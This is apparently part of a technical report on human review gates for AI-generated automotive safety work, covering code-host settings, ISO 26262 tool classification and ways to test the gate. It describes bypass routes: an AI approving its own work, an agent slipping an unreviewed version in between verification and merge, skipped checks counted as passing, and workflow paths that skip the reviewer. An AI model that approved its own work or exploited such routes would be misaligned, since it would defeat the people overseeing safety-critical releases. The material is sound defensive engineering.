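Dismissing outdated approvals is the most important of the optional settings. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* explains that, without this setting, the code merged into the main branch can differ from the code the reviewer read. GitHub stores the differences between the old and new code when a reviewer approves them, and cancels the approval if those differences change. GitHub presents the rule about the latest change as a compromise for complicated proposals with many reviewers, because it preserves earlier approvals. That compromise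 does not suit high-ASIL items, for which every signature should cover the final version.

The gate service acts as a required check. It collects the automated results, ASIL and signatures, runs the decision function, and reports the result to GitHub, which blocks the merge until the check passes. GitHub also counts "skipped" and "neutral" as passing, so the gate service must never send either if it is to fail closed. It should report success only when the function returns "approved", and it should treat a skipped safety check as a failure.

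On GitHub, a reviewer who requests changes blocks the proposal, but if that reviewer is unavailable, anyone with write access can dismiss the objection. Administrators can restrict this right, and for high-ASIL code they should give it only to the people the safety plan names to resolve disputes.

GitLab has comparable settings under other names. Administrators can choose whether a new commit keeps all approvals, removes all of them, or removes only those of code owners whose files have changed. Removing all of them matches the gate's rule. Authors might be able to change the approval rules for a single proposal unless an administrator locks them. Turning on the lock also enforces the project's rules on proposals that are already open.

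Ordinary software teams already use much of this. The UK Health Security Agency's *Branch protection rules* makes most of the settings in the table mandatory and forbids bypassing required pull requests. It only recommends signed commits and makes code-owner review optional. A high-ASIL gate has to make code-owner review mandatory, because the agency's minimum of one approval could come from someone who isn't qualified to judge a torque limit.

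### Requirements databases and electronic signatures

Hazard ratings and requirements often sit in a separate database, so a gate on the code host alone would not cover them, even though the rest of the work depends on them. In the database too, the AI tool must be limited to editing drafts, a registered person must sign them, and the approved version must stay locked until someone opens a new draft. The tool will usually connect through an API, and its account must have the same limits there as in the user interface.

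Many of these products have an electronic signature function because medical companies need one. The function is modeled on Part 11 of Title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, which covers electronic records at companies that the Food and Drug Administration regulates. A signed record must show the signer's name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review or approval. The signature must also stay attached to its record so that nobody can transfer it to another. The rule does not apply to cars, but a safety team can use its requirements as a specification.

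*AI-Assisted Safety + Cybersecurity Engineering*, a design document from the open-source project Rivet, describes a workflow in Siemens' requirements tool Polarion in which an item moves from draft to reviewed to approved with a Part 11 signature. The document marks this summary as unverified. The code host GitLab also presents its requirement to log in again at approval as a way to support such signatures. A login prompt covers only part of the rule, so the company still has to check what the stored record contains.

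An administrator would set up the database for a high-ASIL gate by defining the states, allowing only registered roles to move an item to "approved", and requiring a fresh login for that step. Any change to the text, ASIL or trace links should send the item back to draft.

Hashing a database entry takes more preparation than hashing a file. The database may return the same requirement with its fields in a different order, which would change the hash even though the content is the same. The gate therefore needs a fixed export format that includes the text, the ASIL, the trace links and any attachments. The reviewer should read a page generated from that export, because a signature is weak evidence of review if it covers data the reviewer was not shown.

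### Human control of the gate's settings

Whoever can change the gate's settings can decide what passes, so no AI tool's account may have administrator rights. This is easy to overlook in GitHub's rulesets, a newer alternative to branch protection. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* explains that apps, as well as certain roles and teams, can be exempt from a rule. For high-ASIL branches, the exemption list should be empty.

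The human administrators also need a check. The company can keep the gate's settings in a separate protected repository, where one administrator proposes a change and another approves it. A server applies the approved settings and raises an alarm if the live settings differ. The files that define automated workflows need the same protection because they determine which checks run.

The usual argument for an exemption is that some fixes are urgent. GitHub's *About rulesets* describes a milder arrangement for some rules, in which a contributor asks to bypass a block and a designated group decides. A carmaker could use this when a server fails or a check is broken. It should not let a bypass replace the signature on a high-ASIL item, because a rushed fix is especially likely to contain a mistake. Keeping a qualified reviewer on call is a better way to handle urgent fixes to these items.

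### Eclipse S-CORE's review workflow

Eclipse S-CORE, a public project, manages contributions with the standard features of a code host. According to Eclipse S-CORE's *How to Contribute?*, a pull request is the only way to contribute code. GitHub assigns the required reviewers from the code-owner list, and automated checks start at the same time. The contributor must resolve any problems the checks find. A committer, a project member with the right to accept changes, then reviews the content and approves it. If a proposal ignores the project's templates, the committer returns it to draft. The versioned repository preserves each proposal's history.

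As documented, the workflow satisfies the "always invoked" condition for code. The guide is less complete about what reviewers should look for, and still has "ToDo" notes in place of links to the acceptance criteria and to a description of the automated checks.

In Eclipse S-CORE, an "external" safety manager carries out an additional formal review of the safety plan, safety analyses and safety package. "External" means someone other than the safety manager who created or approved the document. The platform's own safety manager supports the review and then approves it. This is adequate for ASIL B. At ASIL D, the reviewer would need I3 independence, and the project's own safety manager should not make the final decision on the result.

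Access rights also do not guarantee competence. Eclipse S-CORE's *Safety Management Guideline* expects people in safety roles to have the necessary skills already, but exempts committers, for whom "no safety competence needs to be enforced". The project relies partly on its selection of committers to bring in people with safety experience, and its safety plan requires owners of safety-related code to have professional experience. A carmaker that adopts the workflow for ASIL C or D would need a full authority register, so that the right to accept code does not imply the right to approve its safety.

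S-CORE handles later changes much like the gate does. When the project accepts a change request, the affected documents return to "draft", and the safety package is ready for release only when every planned document is "valid" again. The project does not plan a functional safety assessment or a final safety case, leaving both to the companies that build S-CORE into a vehicle.

### Marking AI-authored items, and the example of Rivet

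The gate's rule does not depend on knowing whether an AI was involved, but the gate needs a mark on AI-authored work to identify the person who instructed the tool. The mark also lets engineers list everything a model version wrote if that version turns out to make a systematic mistake.

TODO Group (2026), an association for people who manage open-source work in companies, says such a record could include the model or agent, the instructions that guided it, the level of human review and how the participants assigned responsibility. One idea from its working group is an "AI bill of materials" that would supplement existing inventories of software components.

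Rivet, an open-source tool, implements part of this for safety work. It stores hazards, requirements and trace links as text files next to the code. According to the Rivet introduction, "humans review the diff in the pull request" after agents have written the items and automated checks have run. The repository dates from March 2026 and had two GitHub stars, a measure of popularity, in April, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Rivet is therefore more useful as a published design than as evidence of industrial practice.

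Each item in Rivet can carry a record of its origin, with fields for authorship ("human", "AI" or "AI-assisted"), model, session, time and reviewer. When the coding agent Claude Code edits a file, a small program adds this record automatically. If an AI-authored item becomes "active" without a named reviewer, Rivet's validation command gives a warning.

The design document of April 2026 calls for stricter rules and labels them as proposals:

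| Rule | State in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-authored items and warn if an active one has no reviewer | In use |
| Raise an error if an approved AI-authored item has no reviewer | Proposed |
| Reject an approved item if the reviewer's name is that of an AI | Proposed |
| Require a written reason for approval from ASIL B upwards | Proposed |
| Show an item's authors, reviews and changes in one history | Proposed |

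The Rivet project planned the stricter error and the check for AI reviewers for version 0.5.0. It has since released that version and several more, up to 0.8.0 on 3 May 2026, but the release notes list neither feature. Version 0.6.0 added a related safeguard. If an item cites a file, Rivet stores the file's hash and warns when the file changes, and a strict option makes the warning more severe.

The proposed check on reviewers' names would catch honest mistakes, such as an agent entering itself as the reviewer. The design document says the check also closes the loophole of an AI approving its own work, but that would require the name to be trustworthy. A reviewer field in a text file is evidence only if a server fills it in after a fresh login or a signature backs it. Rivet's developers state that the tool offers no electronic signatures and that companies need a separate process for them.

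Rivet signs the list of hashes for each of its releases, and in May 2026 its developer added records of how the release files were built. These let a user confirm that a copy of the program is genuine, but not who approved a hazard rating in a project that uses it.

A company could combine Rivet's records with a protected branch and the gate service described above. The server would run the validation command and treat warnings about missing reviewers as failures, and the gate would compare the reviewer field with the signed approval.

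The wording of the mark also matters. In LKML's *Re: Stop false review statements*, a May 2026 discussion on the Linux kernel mailing list, one developer objects to AI agents using the label "Reviewed-by" because it implies that a person takes binding responsibility for the change, and because other tools send later questions to the address in it. Another participant replies that maintainers need to know when sashiko, an AI reviewer, has found no problems. A separate label such as "AI-checked" would address both concerns. The signer's field in an approval record should accept only people in the authority register.

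## How the gate affects the classification and qualification of the AI tool

The human review gate also affects how much a company has to prove about the AI tool. Clause 11 of ISO 26262-8 covers confidence in software tools, from compilers to test programs. It determines when a company must qualify a tool, which means producing evidence that the tool is suitable for the company's safety work. If a human review would catch the tool's mistakes, the company may not need to qualify it. That saves a lot of work, but it depends on how carefully the reviewers read.

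### From use case to tool confidence level

The analysis starts with how engineers use the tool. *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Development* (Bagnara, 2021) lists what the company has to determine first: the tool's identity, configuration, use case and operating environment, the highest ASIL involved, and the qualification methods. For an AI tool, the configuration should include the model version, the prompt and the documents the model can search, because a change to any of them can change the output.

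Engineers then list the errors the tool could make in that use and rate each one on two scales. Tool impact (TI) is rated TI1 if they can argue that a malfunction could neither introduce an error into the safety-related system nor fail to detect one. Otherwise it is TI2. Tool error detection (TD) rates their confidence that a measure, inside the tool or later in the process, will prevent or catch the wrong output. TD1 means high confidence, TD2 medium, and TD3 anything less. TÜV SÜD's *ISO 26262 Certificates for Tools* describes TD3 as detection by coincidence.

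The two ratings give the tool confidence level (TCL), using a table that Ansys' *ISO26262* (2022) reproduces from the standard.

| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

Tools classified as TCL2 or TCL3 must be qualified, while TCL1 tools need no qualification. At a higher level, the company needs more confidence in the tool itself because the tool's errors are less likely to be caught elsewhere. TCL1 is therefore not a mark of quality. Siemens' *Clearing the Fog of ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* criticises vendors who advertise that a tool has "achieved" a certain TCL, since the level depends on how a particular project uses the tool.

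According to Tudoor's *Why Do We Need Tool Classification and Qualification?*, engineers assign a TCL to each combination of use case and error, so one language model can have several TCLs. A model that drafts the torque monitor's code is TI2 because it can introduce an error, and the same model is also TI2 if it checks the code, because it can miss one. LDRA's *Test tool qualification for functional safety* puts the company's own test tools in TI2 because they can miss errors.

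A team might still argue that an AI checker is only TI1 because a full human review follows. *Renesas FuSa Support for Automotive (4)* (Guo, 2022) uses similar reasoning for simulators. It classifies a simulator as TI1 when engineers run it as a quick check before verifying on the real hardware, and as TI2 when the simulation replaces part of that verification. The comparison is weak if reviewers see the AI's comments before they read, because a clean report may make them less careful. TÜV SÜD assigns TI2 to every tool that engineers rely on in the safety lifecycle.

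### Qualification methods

The standard offers four methods for qualifying a tool. Their ratings depend on the TCL and the ASIL, as the tables in Ansys (for TCL3) and LDRA (for TCL2) show.

| Method | TCL2, ASIL A to C | TCL2, ASIL D | TCL3, ASIL A and B | TCL3, ASIL C and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increased confidence from use | Highly recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended | Recommended |
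| Evaluation of the tool's development process | Highly recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended | Recommended |
| Validation of the tool | Recommended | Highly recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Development to a safety standard | Recommended | Highly recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |

Siemens disagrees with one row, stating that the 2018 edition no longer highly recommends development to a safety standard for TCL2. A company planning to use that method should check a licensed copy of the standard. Under ISO's general rules, the four methods are alternatives, and the company picks a suitable combination. It should prefer the more highly recommended methods and must justify its choice.

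For ASIL D, TCL2 and TCL3 call for the same qualification methods, so moving a tool from TCL3 to TCL2 saves little work. Only TCL1 avoids qualification. This gives a project a strong incentive to rate confidence in its human review as "high" when "medium" would be more accurate.

Most of these methods suit AI models poorly. According to TÜV SÜD, confidence from use requires an unchanged specification and comparable conditions. But vendors replace their models often. TÜV SÜD noted in 2013 that nobody had yet developed an automotive tool in full compliance with ISO 26262, and a general-purpose language model is unlikely to be developed that way. Evaluating the development process means auditing the vendor and repeating the audit for each new version.

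The remaining option is validation, for which Tudoor gives three criteria: the company must show that the tool meets its specified requirements, analyse any malfunctions that occur, and examine how the tool reacts to abnormal conditions such as incomplete input. Bagnara adds that the tests must run in the user's own environment with the production configuration, and estimates that a MISRA checker needs thousands of tests and a compiler tens of thousands.

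Suppose a company specifies that an AI model that checks requirements for wrong time limits may miss at most 1% of them. To validate this with 95% confidence, the company would have to test the model on about 300 known wrong limits without a single miss, and repeat the test for each new model version. A broader specification would be much harder to meet, judging by how many faults the models missed in the requirements study by Shefa and colleagues.

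### What the gate contributes

ZVEI gives the example of a program that generates C code from a design model. The generator is TCL3 if nobody checks the code, but TCL1 if engineers fully verify the code with tests, reviews and static analysis.

The review gate can do the same for an AI tool. A model that drafts the torque monitor is TI2. The gate holds the draft until a qualified person has compared it with the requirement. If the company can justify high confidence that this person will catch the model's errors, the rating is TD1 and the tool is TCL1.

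The definition of TD1 sets no numerical threshold. Siemens calls the rating subjective and thinks a vendor would find TD1 hard to claim without good evidence. Suppose the model drafts 1,000 requirements and 50 contain a serious error. Reviewers who catch 90% of these miss 5, and reviewers who catch 60% miss 20. A company could claim TD1 in either case unless someone had measured the detection rate, for example by placing known errors (seeded defects) in the review material.

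The gate requires signatures only for ASIL C and D, but clause 11 also applies to tools used at ASIL A and B. At those levels, the TD rating has to be based on ordinary verification reviews and tests. A company that classifies a tool once, relying on the gate, and then uses it on ASIL B code has no basis for claiming TCL1 for that use.

ZVEI also accepts TD1 for a code generator when developers run a second generator and compare the results, since the two are unlikely to fail in the same way. Kim and colleagues found that different language models often make the same mistakes, so this reasoning does not apply to them.

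Companies should also avoid counting the same reviewer twice. One report might rate the drafting model TD1 because an AI checker and a human reviewer follow it, and another might rate the checker TD1 because of the same human reviewer. The draft then appears to have two layers of protection, but both ratings are wrong if the reviewer stops reading carefully.

### When reviews are skipped or shallow

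The AI tool's classification changes as soon as the review changes, even if nobody updates the report. The table below assumes that no other measure would catch the tool's errors.

| What reviewers do | Detection | Level | Consequence at ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read every item against its requirement and find nearly all serious errors | TD1 | TCL1 | No qualification |
| Read every item but often miss some kinds of error | TD2 | TCL2 | Qualification, preferably by validation |
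| Sign without reading, or go around the gate | TD3 | TCL3 | Qualification, preferably by validation |

Later tests can catch some errors that a weak review misses. If the AI tool writes torque monitor code that reacts too slowly, a timing test may reveal the delay. But if the tool writes the wrong time limit into the requirement, testers will probably test against that limit, and the code will pass.

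The approval log shows when a review was skipped, but not when a reviewer signed without checking carefully. A project could therefore hold a TCL1 report for a tool that has actually been TCL3 for six months. Every item the tool drafted in that time would have been approved without tool qualification or an effective review. The team would have to review all those items again or validate the tool retrospectively, and the tool might not pass.

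ZVEI warns that changes to the process, such as removing a redundant tool, can invalidate the argument for a TCL. Cutting each review from thirty minutes to five can also invalidate it. The classification should therefore state the model version and what it assumes about the reviewers, including their qualifications and maximum daily workload. If any of these changes, engineers should repeat the analysis.

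Bagnara explains that manually verifying a compiler's output reduces the need to qualify the compiler, while using a checker to justify dropping tests increases the need to qualify the checker. If a manager lets reviewers read only a sample because the AI checker performs well, part of the reason for the checker's TCL1 rating no longer holds.

### NVIDIA's requirements reviewer

NVIDIA has applied this argument to a language-model tool. *Applying AI to safety-critical product development* (Di Miscio and Saracino, 2026) describes software that reviews the requirements for DriveOS, the company's operating system for in-car computers. It checks whether requirements are properly broken down, correct, complete and consistent with each other. The tool reports its findings, and an engineer decides what to do about them.

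The motive for using AI is volume. Thousands of work products can form tens of millions of pairs that might contradict each other (5,000 give about 12.5 million), and the presenters estimate that manual review would take tens of thousands of engineering days. A sensible manual review would be smaller, since the items in most pairs are probably unrelated, but the volume would still be a real problem.

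Di Miscio and Saracino divide the tool into eight processing phases. A phase is deterministic if the same input always gives the same output.

| Phase | What happens | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The service starts and loads its configuration | Deterministic |
| 2 | It receives and validates a request | Deterministic |
| 3 | It retrieves the input from a knowledge base | Deterministic |
| 4 | It prepares the material for search by meaning | Hybrid |
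| 5 | It combines the input data | Hybrid |
| 6 | Specialised AI agents analyse the requirements in several stages | Mostly language model |
| 7 | It stores the results | Deterministic |
| 8 | It transfers results and review records to an analytics database | Deterministic |

This division lets engineers test five phases like any other software and concentrate on the rest. The presenters then name four risks.

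| Risk | Phase | Effect | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1: malformed input | 3 | False alarms, missed faults or unintelligible content | Prevention by the user and the input tool, detection in the reviewer |
| R2: malformed output | 8 | Reversed verdicts or a corrupted results file | Prevention by the user and at the interface, detection in the database tool |
| R3: false alarm | 6 | An engineer may misinterpret the finding | Measures in the tool, workflow rules, later activities |
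| R4: missed fault | 6 | An error in the requirements stays hidden until late in development | Measures in the tool, workflow rules, later activities |

None of the four is assigned to phase 4 or 5, so R4 has to cover the case where a search leaves out a related requirement and hides any contradiction with it.

The presenters rate the tool TI2 and TD1 and expect the assessment to confirm TCL1. The tool cannot edit requirements, which limits the harm it can do, but it can still mask an error, so it cannot be rated TI1. Its findings may be used only to support other evidence that the requirements are adequate.

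TD1 is fairly easy to defend for R1 and R2, because ordinary software can check formats and compare stored results. It is much harder to defend for R4, because when the tool misses a fault, the engineer gets no warning of where to look. Someone has to read the requirement as carefully as if the tool had never run, or a later activity has to expose the fault.

To reduce R4, Di Miscio and Saracino tune the tool for high recall and accept more false alarms. They argue that an unnecessary second look takes little effort, and is useful if nobody has looked before. This is reasonable as long as the number of alarms stays manageable. Shefa and colleagues found that GPT-5 caught 47% of faults and wrongly flagged 24% of sound points. At those rates, a set of 1,000 points with 50 faults would produce about 24 correct alarms and 228 false ones. Engineers who dismiss nearly ten false alarms for each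 correct one may start to dismiss the correct ones too.

Measuring the tool's quality is also difficult. The presenters use a "golden" reference set and warn that traditional text metrics misjudge safety-critical nuances. ROUGE, for example, counts the words two texts share, so a finding with "50 milliseconds" gets almost full marks against an otherwise identical reference with "500 milliseconds".

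### Why NVIDIA puts reviewers before generators

Di Miscio and Saracino want companies to introduce AI reviewers before AI generators. A reviewer leaves the work product unchanged, so the main danger is that people trust it too much, whereas a generator can put errors directly into a requirement. Starting with reviewers also gives companies time to build controls, and the reviewers could later check what generators write, with a person overseeing both. They would allow generation only with deterministic controls in place and after review has become "boringly reliable".

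This order makes sense for a tool added to an existing human review. Even then, R3 shows that a reviewer can indirectly introduce an error if an engineer believes a false alarm and "corrects" a sound requirement. But the engineer has to make that change, and the gate will hold the new version for another review.

Once a generator depends on the AI reviewer to catch its errors, the reviewer has a different use case and needs a new classification, because the earlier TCL1 rating does not transfer. In the related case of AI model training, Validas' *Tool qualification for high risk AI applications* argues that training tools can often be TCL1 because later verification catches their errors, whereas verification tools typically need TCL3 and full qualification because their errors can hide real defects. Validas sells tool qualification, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning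 follows from the standard's table.

### Classifying the gate software

The gate software needs a classification too. It writes no requirements or code, but a malfunction could let an unreviewed change through, so it is TI2. Siemens' *Confidence in the Use of Software Tools per ISO 26262* reaches a similar conclusion about lifecycle-management software, which stores requirements and their history. This software affects safety less directly than some other tools, but companies that use it still have to determine how much confidence they need in it. The open-source project Eclipse S-CORE also assesses its tools this way. Its draft *GitHub Verification Report* evaluates the platform that hosts the project's code reviews and automated checks.

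The following ratings are a reasonable starting point for the gate in this reference if the small verification program described earlier rechecks every high-ASIL item before a software release.

| Failure of the gate | What would catch it | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks a sound item | The author complains | TI1, TCL1 |
| Releases an item without a valid signature | The verification program checks the signatures | TI2, TD1, TCL1 |
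| Releases a different version from the one signed | The verification program compares the hashes | TI2, TD1, TCL1 |
| Calculates too low an ASIL | The verification program, if it calculates the level separately | TI2, TD1, TCL1 |
| Calculates too low an ASIL, and both programs share the faulty code | Chance | TI2, TD3, TCL3 |
| Fails to record a rejection | The reviewer may notice | TI2, TD3, TCL3 |

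A similar example in ZVEI supports the hash comparison. If a configuration management tool delivers the wrong version of a file, a checksum held in an external database will reveal the mistake, which gives TD1.

The last row shows where the design needs work. The gate could send each reviewer a signed receipt for every verdict, and the verification program could compare the receipts with the log. That would be easier than qualifying the whole gate for ASIL D.

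No later step would catch the verification program's errors, so the program is TI2, TD3 and TCL3, and the company has to qualify it. Qualification is practical because the program is small, deterministic and precisely specified.

Bagnara and LDRA both include an independent confirmation review of the tool reports. LDRA cites subclause 11.4.10 for this review, but ISO's contents list for the 2018 edition ends 11.4 at 11.4.9, so the reference may come from the first edition. The review is worth doing in any case, because someone outside the project is more likely to question an optimistic TD1 rating.

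### Can a tool classification cover human work?

Safety engineers disagree about how much to rely on this argument. ELISA, an open-source project on Linux in safety-critical systems, held a workshop in London in June 2026 and described how far to trust AI tools as a "very live" debate. In the workshop slides *AI-Based Tooling*, Charrier (2026) asked whether a company could qualify an AI tool for certification credit without human involvement, given that its results are probabilistic.

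One side holds that clause 11 already deals with people. TÜV SÜD explicitly counts reviews, tests and quality gates as ways to detect tool errors. Bagnara stresses that a tool can be qualified only in its specific context of use and that the user has final responsibility. On this view, an AI model is one more unreliable tool. Validas says that at TCL1 the company should not rely on the tool and has to verify all of its output by hand, which can cost more than qualifying it.

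Critics object that the classification treats the human check as fixed, although the tool may change how people work. *The Competence Shadow* (2026), a paper on AI assistance in safety engineering, points out that two failure analyses can look identical even when one reflects thorough human reasoning and the other consists of AI suggestions that engineers accepted without exploring further. It calls for assessors to examine both the analysis and how people and AI produced it. In *Culture Clashes*, Thomas and Wagner (2026) also list over-reliance and unjustified rejection of useful tools among the risks of language models in safety-critical engineering. Even for conventional tools, a former quality engineer writing for Siemens says the leading cause of defects is people not following the process.

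NVIDIA wants the tool because people cannot review everything, but the TCL1 rating is strongest if they do. The two are compatible if engineers still read every requirement and the tool only adds comparisons that nobody would otherwise make. If the tool then misses a contradiction, the project is no worse off than it would be without the tool. The two are incompatible if the safety case includes a claim that the tool's comparisons cover all the pairs, or if engineers start reading only what the tool has flagged.

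Clause 11 is still usable despite this objection. It requires confidence that someone will detect the tool's errors, and a company can support that by measuring its reviewers' performance while they use the AI tool. Results from before the tool was introduced are not enough, because they cannot show whether it has made reviewers less careful. The weakness is that a company can claim TD1 based only on a procedure and a list of signatures, and an assessor may accept it.

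A company that cannot support TD1 should choose a lower rating and accept that the tool will need qualification. Semiconductor Engineering's *For SoC ISO 26262 compliance, should all EDA tools be TCL1?* explains that clause 11 aims for a trustworthy development process, and that TCL2 or TCL3 is acceptable with qualification. If an AI model cannot pass validation for ASIL D, the remaining option is to narrow its use. The model could draft the torque monitor's code, where timing tests would expose many errors, while an engineer sets the time limit.

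## Testing that the gate holds

A review gate can let items through without review even if its workflow diagram looks sound. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an approval queue meant to hold every decision reserved for a person. An audit found that some scripts went ahead without approval when a component was missing. The company therefore has to test its review gate, and test it again after every change.

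Nobody appears to have published such a test for automotive engineering. Zinovyeva and colleagues evaluated a coding assistant in the AUMOVIO pilot, Di Miscio and Saracino analysed the errors of NVIDIA's requirements reviewer, and Wu and colleagues measured how well models rate hazards. *An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems* (Slotosch, 2025) proposes an ISO 26262 toolchain in which conventional checks such as static analysis validate the AI's output, but it does not report a trial. The closest tests come from aerospace engineering, ordinary software development and the control of AI agents.

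### The properties to prove

The team first writes down what must always be true. Each property has to be specific enough for a test to show it false, which rules out statements such as "the gate is secure". For the gate in this reference, the list could be:

1. No ASIL C or D item is released without a valid approval of that exact version from every required reviewer.
2. No approval from an AI tool's account counts.
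3. Nobody's approval counts for a change that they wrote or instructed an AI tool to make.
4. An authorised reviewer's rejection blocks that version, whatever the automated checks report, unless the person named in the safety plan overturns it.
5. Any edit to an item, its parent requirement or its ASIL cancels the earlier approvals.
6. An item without a usable ASIL counts as ASIL D.
7. A lost connection, a missing record or a check that cannot run blocks release.
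8. Every attempt to approve or release an item leaves a log entry, including the attempts that the gate refuses.
9. No single person, and no AI tool, can change the gate's settings or its list of signers.
10. An item that has passed its checks and has all its approvals can be released.

The last property is there because a gate that blocked everything would satisfy the first seven, but engineers would soon find a way around it.

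Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, use a similar list for AI workflows that end in an irreversible action, such as merging code. Before the action runs, a small program checks that the approval matches the exact artifact, the policy version in force and the path the workflow took. They point out that passing these checks does not make the reviewer's decision correct, and the same is true of every test in this section.

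### A matrix of 120 cases

The basic test has 120 cases, one for each combination of five classes (QM and ASIL A to D), four kinds of account (AI tool, author, reviewer and gate administrator) and the six item states. In each case, the account tries to approve the item. The reviewer in these cases is independent of the author and has authority up to ASIL D. The following cases show the expected results.

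| Class | Account | Item state | Expected result | Reason in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | Reviewer | Awaiting human review | Accepted | Valid approval |
| D | AI tool | Awaiting human review | Refused | Account is not in the authority register |
| D | Author | Awaiting human review | Refused | Own work |
| D | Administrator | Awaiting human review | Refused | Role has no right to sign |
| D | Reviewer | Draft | Refused | No fixed version to sign |
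| C | Reviewer | Automated checks | Refused | Check results are not complete |
| C | Reviewer | Rejected | Refused | A new version is needed |
| B | Reviewer | Approved | Refused | No signature is due |
| QM | AI tool | Awaiting human review | Refused, with an alarm | State contradicts the class |

Only two of the 120 attempts should succeed, those in which the reviewer approves an ASIL C or D item awaiting human review. The gate should refuse the other 118. In the last row of the table, the tester has to force the QM item into the awaiting-review state, because the basic rule never puts it there. If the company also sends doubtful low-ASIL items to reviewers, it has to change the expected results for those classes.

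After each attempt, the test program reads the log and compares the item and the shared code with their state before it. The test fails if a refusal was not logged or if a refused attempt changed anything. The test should use the real login and permission system, through both the user interface and the API, because a correct decision function doesn't protect the item if an account can bypass it.

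The same matrix can be used to test other actions. If each account tries to write directly to the shared code, the system should refuse all 120 attempts, since only the gate service may add versions there. A run that tests rejection should confirm that a reviewer who notices a mistake after signing can still stop the item before release.

Every case in the matrix has one reviewer, one version and a known ASIL, so the matrix does not test several properties. The team needs extra cases for them, and the ones here use the invented people from the authority register.

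| Extra case | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Okafor, who may sign up to ASIL B, approves a change to the torque monitor | Refused |
| Meyer approves a change that an agent made on Meyer's instructions | Refused |
| Rossi approves a change the day after Rossi's register entry expires | Refused |
| Rossi approves version 4, and the author then submits version 5 | Version 5 needs its own approval |
| Only one of two required reviewers approves | The item keeps waiting |
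| The item has no trace link to a requirement | The item counts as ASIL D |

Bindschaedler and colleagues gave their path checker 999 artificial workflow plans, some with a missing approval step, the wrong kind of step or a step that covered only some of the paths. The checker accepted every sound plan and rejected every faulty one. They also generated reviewer credentials that were valid, missing, expired or for the wrong role, and the program blocked all but the valid ones. As they acknowledge, these tests do not measure whether someone could bypass the system in real use.

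### Altering the rules on purpose

A gate may pass all its tests because it is correct, or because the tests are too weak to expose its errors. Mutation testing helps distinguish the two. An engineer puts one deliberate error into a copy of the gate's rules, called a mutant, and runs the tests on it. If no test fails, either the test suite has a gap or the change did not affect the gate's behavior.

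| Change to the decision function | Test that should fail |
|---|---|
| "QM, A or B" becomes "QM, A, B or C" | A reviewer approves an ASIL C item |
| "Every required reviewer" becomes "any required reviewer" | One of two required reviewers approves |
| An approval of "this version" becomes an approval of "any version" | The author edits an approved item |
| An unknown level becomes QM instead of D | An item has no trace link |
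| The lines for rejections and failed checks change places | None |

The 120-case matrix would catch only the first of these mutants, and the extra cases catch the next three. No test can catch the last one, because both lines return "rejected" and their order does not affect the result. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026), which injects ten types of fault to evaluate a test suite for AI agent controls, does not count such harmless changes as misses. An engineer has to read each surviving mutant to decide whether it is harmless or reveals a missing test.

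Mutation analysis is well established for access rules. *A Survey of Access Control Misconfiguration Detection Techniques* (2023) credits Martin and colleagues with proposing it first. *Mutation Analysis for Security* (2013) lists standard alterations, such as turning a prohibition into a permission or replacing one role with another. Another alteration tests the default applied when no rule matches. In a review gate, that default should always be refusal.

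Mutation testing can also expose errors in the checking software itself. *Text2NGAC* (2026) applied eight kinds of alteration to access policies that language models had extracted, with 30 mutants of each kind per dataset. The researchers found a gap in their own verifier that they had missed when they shipped it. *Bounded Loops* (2026) recommends testing a gate with defects that the gate's author did not write, since authors tend to know where their gate is too permissive but overlook where it is too strict. A second engineer should therefore choose at least some of the mutants.

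The closest engineering example tests a gate by altering the item under review instead of the gate's rules. In *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, Tan (2026) used an AI model to write a program that draws part of an aircraft wing, and an automated gate to check the resulting geometry. Before the study, Tan tested the gate on 32 cases, including deliberately damaged versions of a sound program, and it gave the expected verdict every time. A carmaker can test its automated checks the same way, for example by submitting a torque monitor with a broken trace link.

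### Searching every order of events

The matrix tests one action at a time, but some errors appear only when several actions happen in a particular order. Model checking can find these errors. Engineers write a simplified model of the gate that specifies its states, the events that change them and the properties that must hold. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) explains that TLC, a widely used model checker, explores the reachable states of a finite model and returns a counterexample if it finds a violation.

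The gate is small enough to search completely. Six item states, five classes and four yes-or-no facts (whether the checks passed, an approval exists, a rejection exists, and someone has edited the item since the approval) give at most 480 combinations (6 × 5 × 2⁴).

Suppose the gate verifies the approval in one step and merges "the latest version" in the next. The model checker might return this sequence:

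1. Rossi approves version 4 of the torque monitor.
2. The gate verifies Rossi's approval.
3. A coding agent submits version 5.
4. The gate merges the latest version, which is now version 5.

Nobody has reviewed version 5. An ordinary test would rarely find this error, because the third event has to fall within the fraction of a second between the second and the fourth. Engineers fix it by making the merge command name the exact version that the gate verified, so the code host rejects any other version. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a merge script with this protection at Bashi AI, a London fintech startup.

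A simpler analysis can show whether any route avoids the reviewer. In *Agentproof*, Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026) turn an AI agent's workflow into a graph of steps and remove all the human approval steps. If a search from the start still reaches a sensitive action, the program prints the path. In their collection of 18 workflows, 55% broke a rule requiring human approval. They built the collection to test the program, so this figure doesn't measure how common the problem is in industry.

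For the torque monitor, the workflow graph should include ordinary merges, bulk imports, urgent fixes and repairs by administrators. If the review step is removed from the graph, none of these routes should reach the shared code. The analysis takes less than a second for graphs of up to 5,000 steps, so a server can repeat it whenever the workflow changes.

Both methods examine a description of the gate. If an engineer adds an import script and forgets to update the description, the analysis will still report that every route is covered. It is safer to generate the description from the live configuration where possible, and to test the running system as well.

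### Breaking the services the gate depends on

The gate depends on an identity service, a requirements database, a log and the network between them. In fault injection, testers make each of these fail and check that the gate fails closed.

| Injected fault | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The identity service does not answer | The gate accepts no new approvals, and the item waits |
| The authority register is unavailable | No approval counts, and the item stays blocked |
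| The requirements database is unavailable | The item counts as ASIL D |
| An automated check crashes, or the code host skips it | The gate rejects the item |
| The log has no storage left | No approval or release takes effect |
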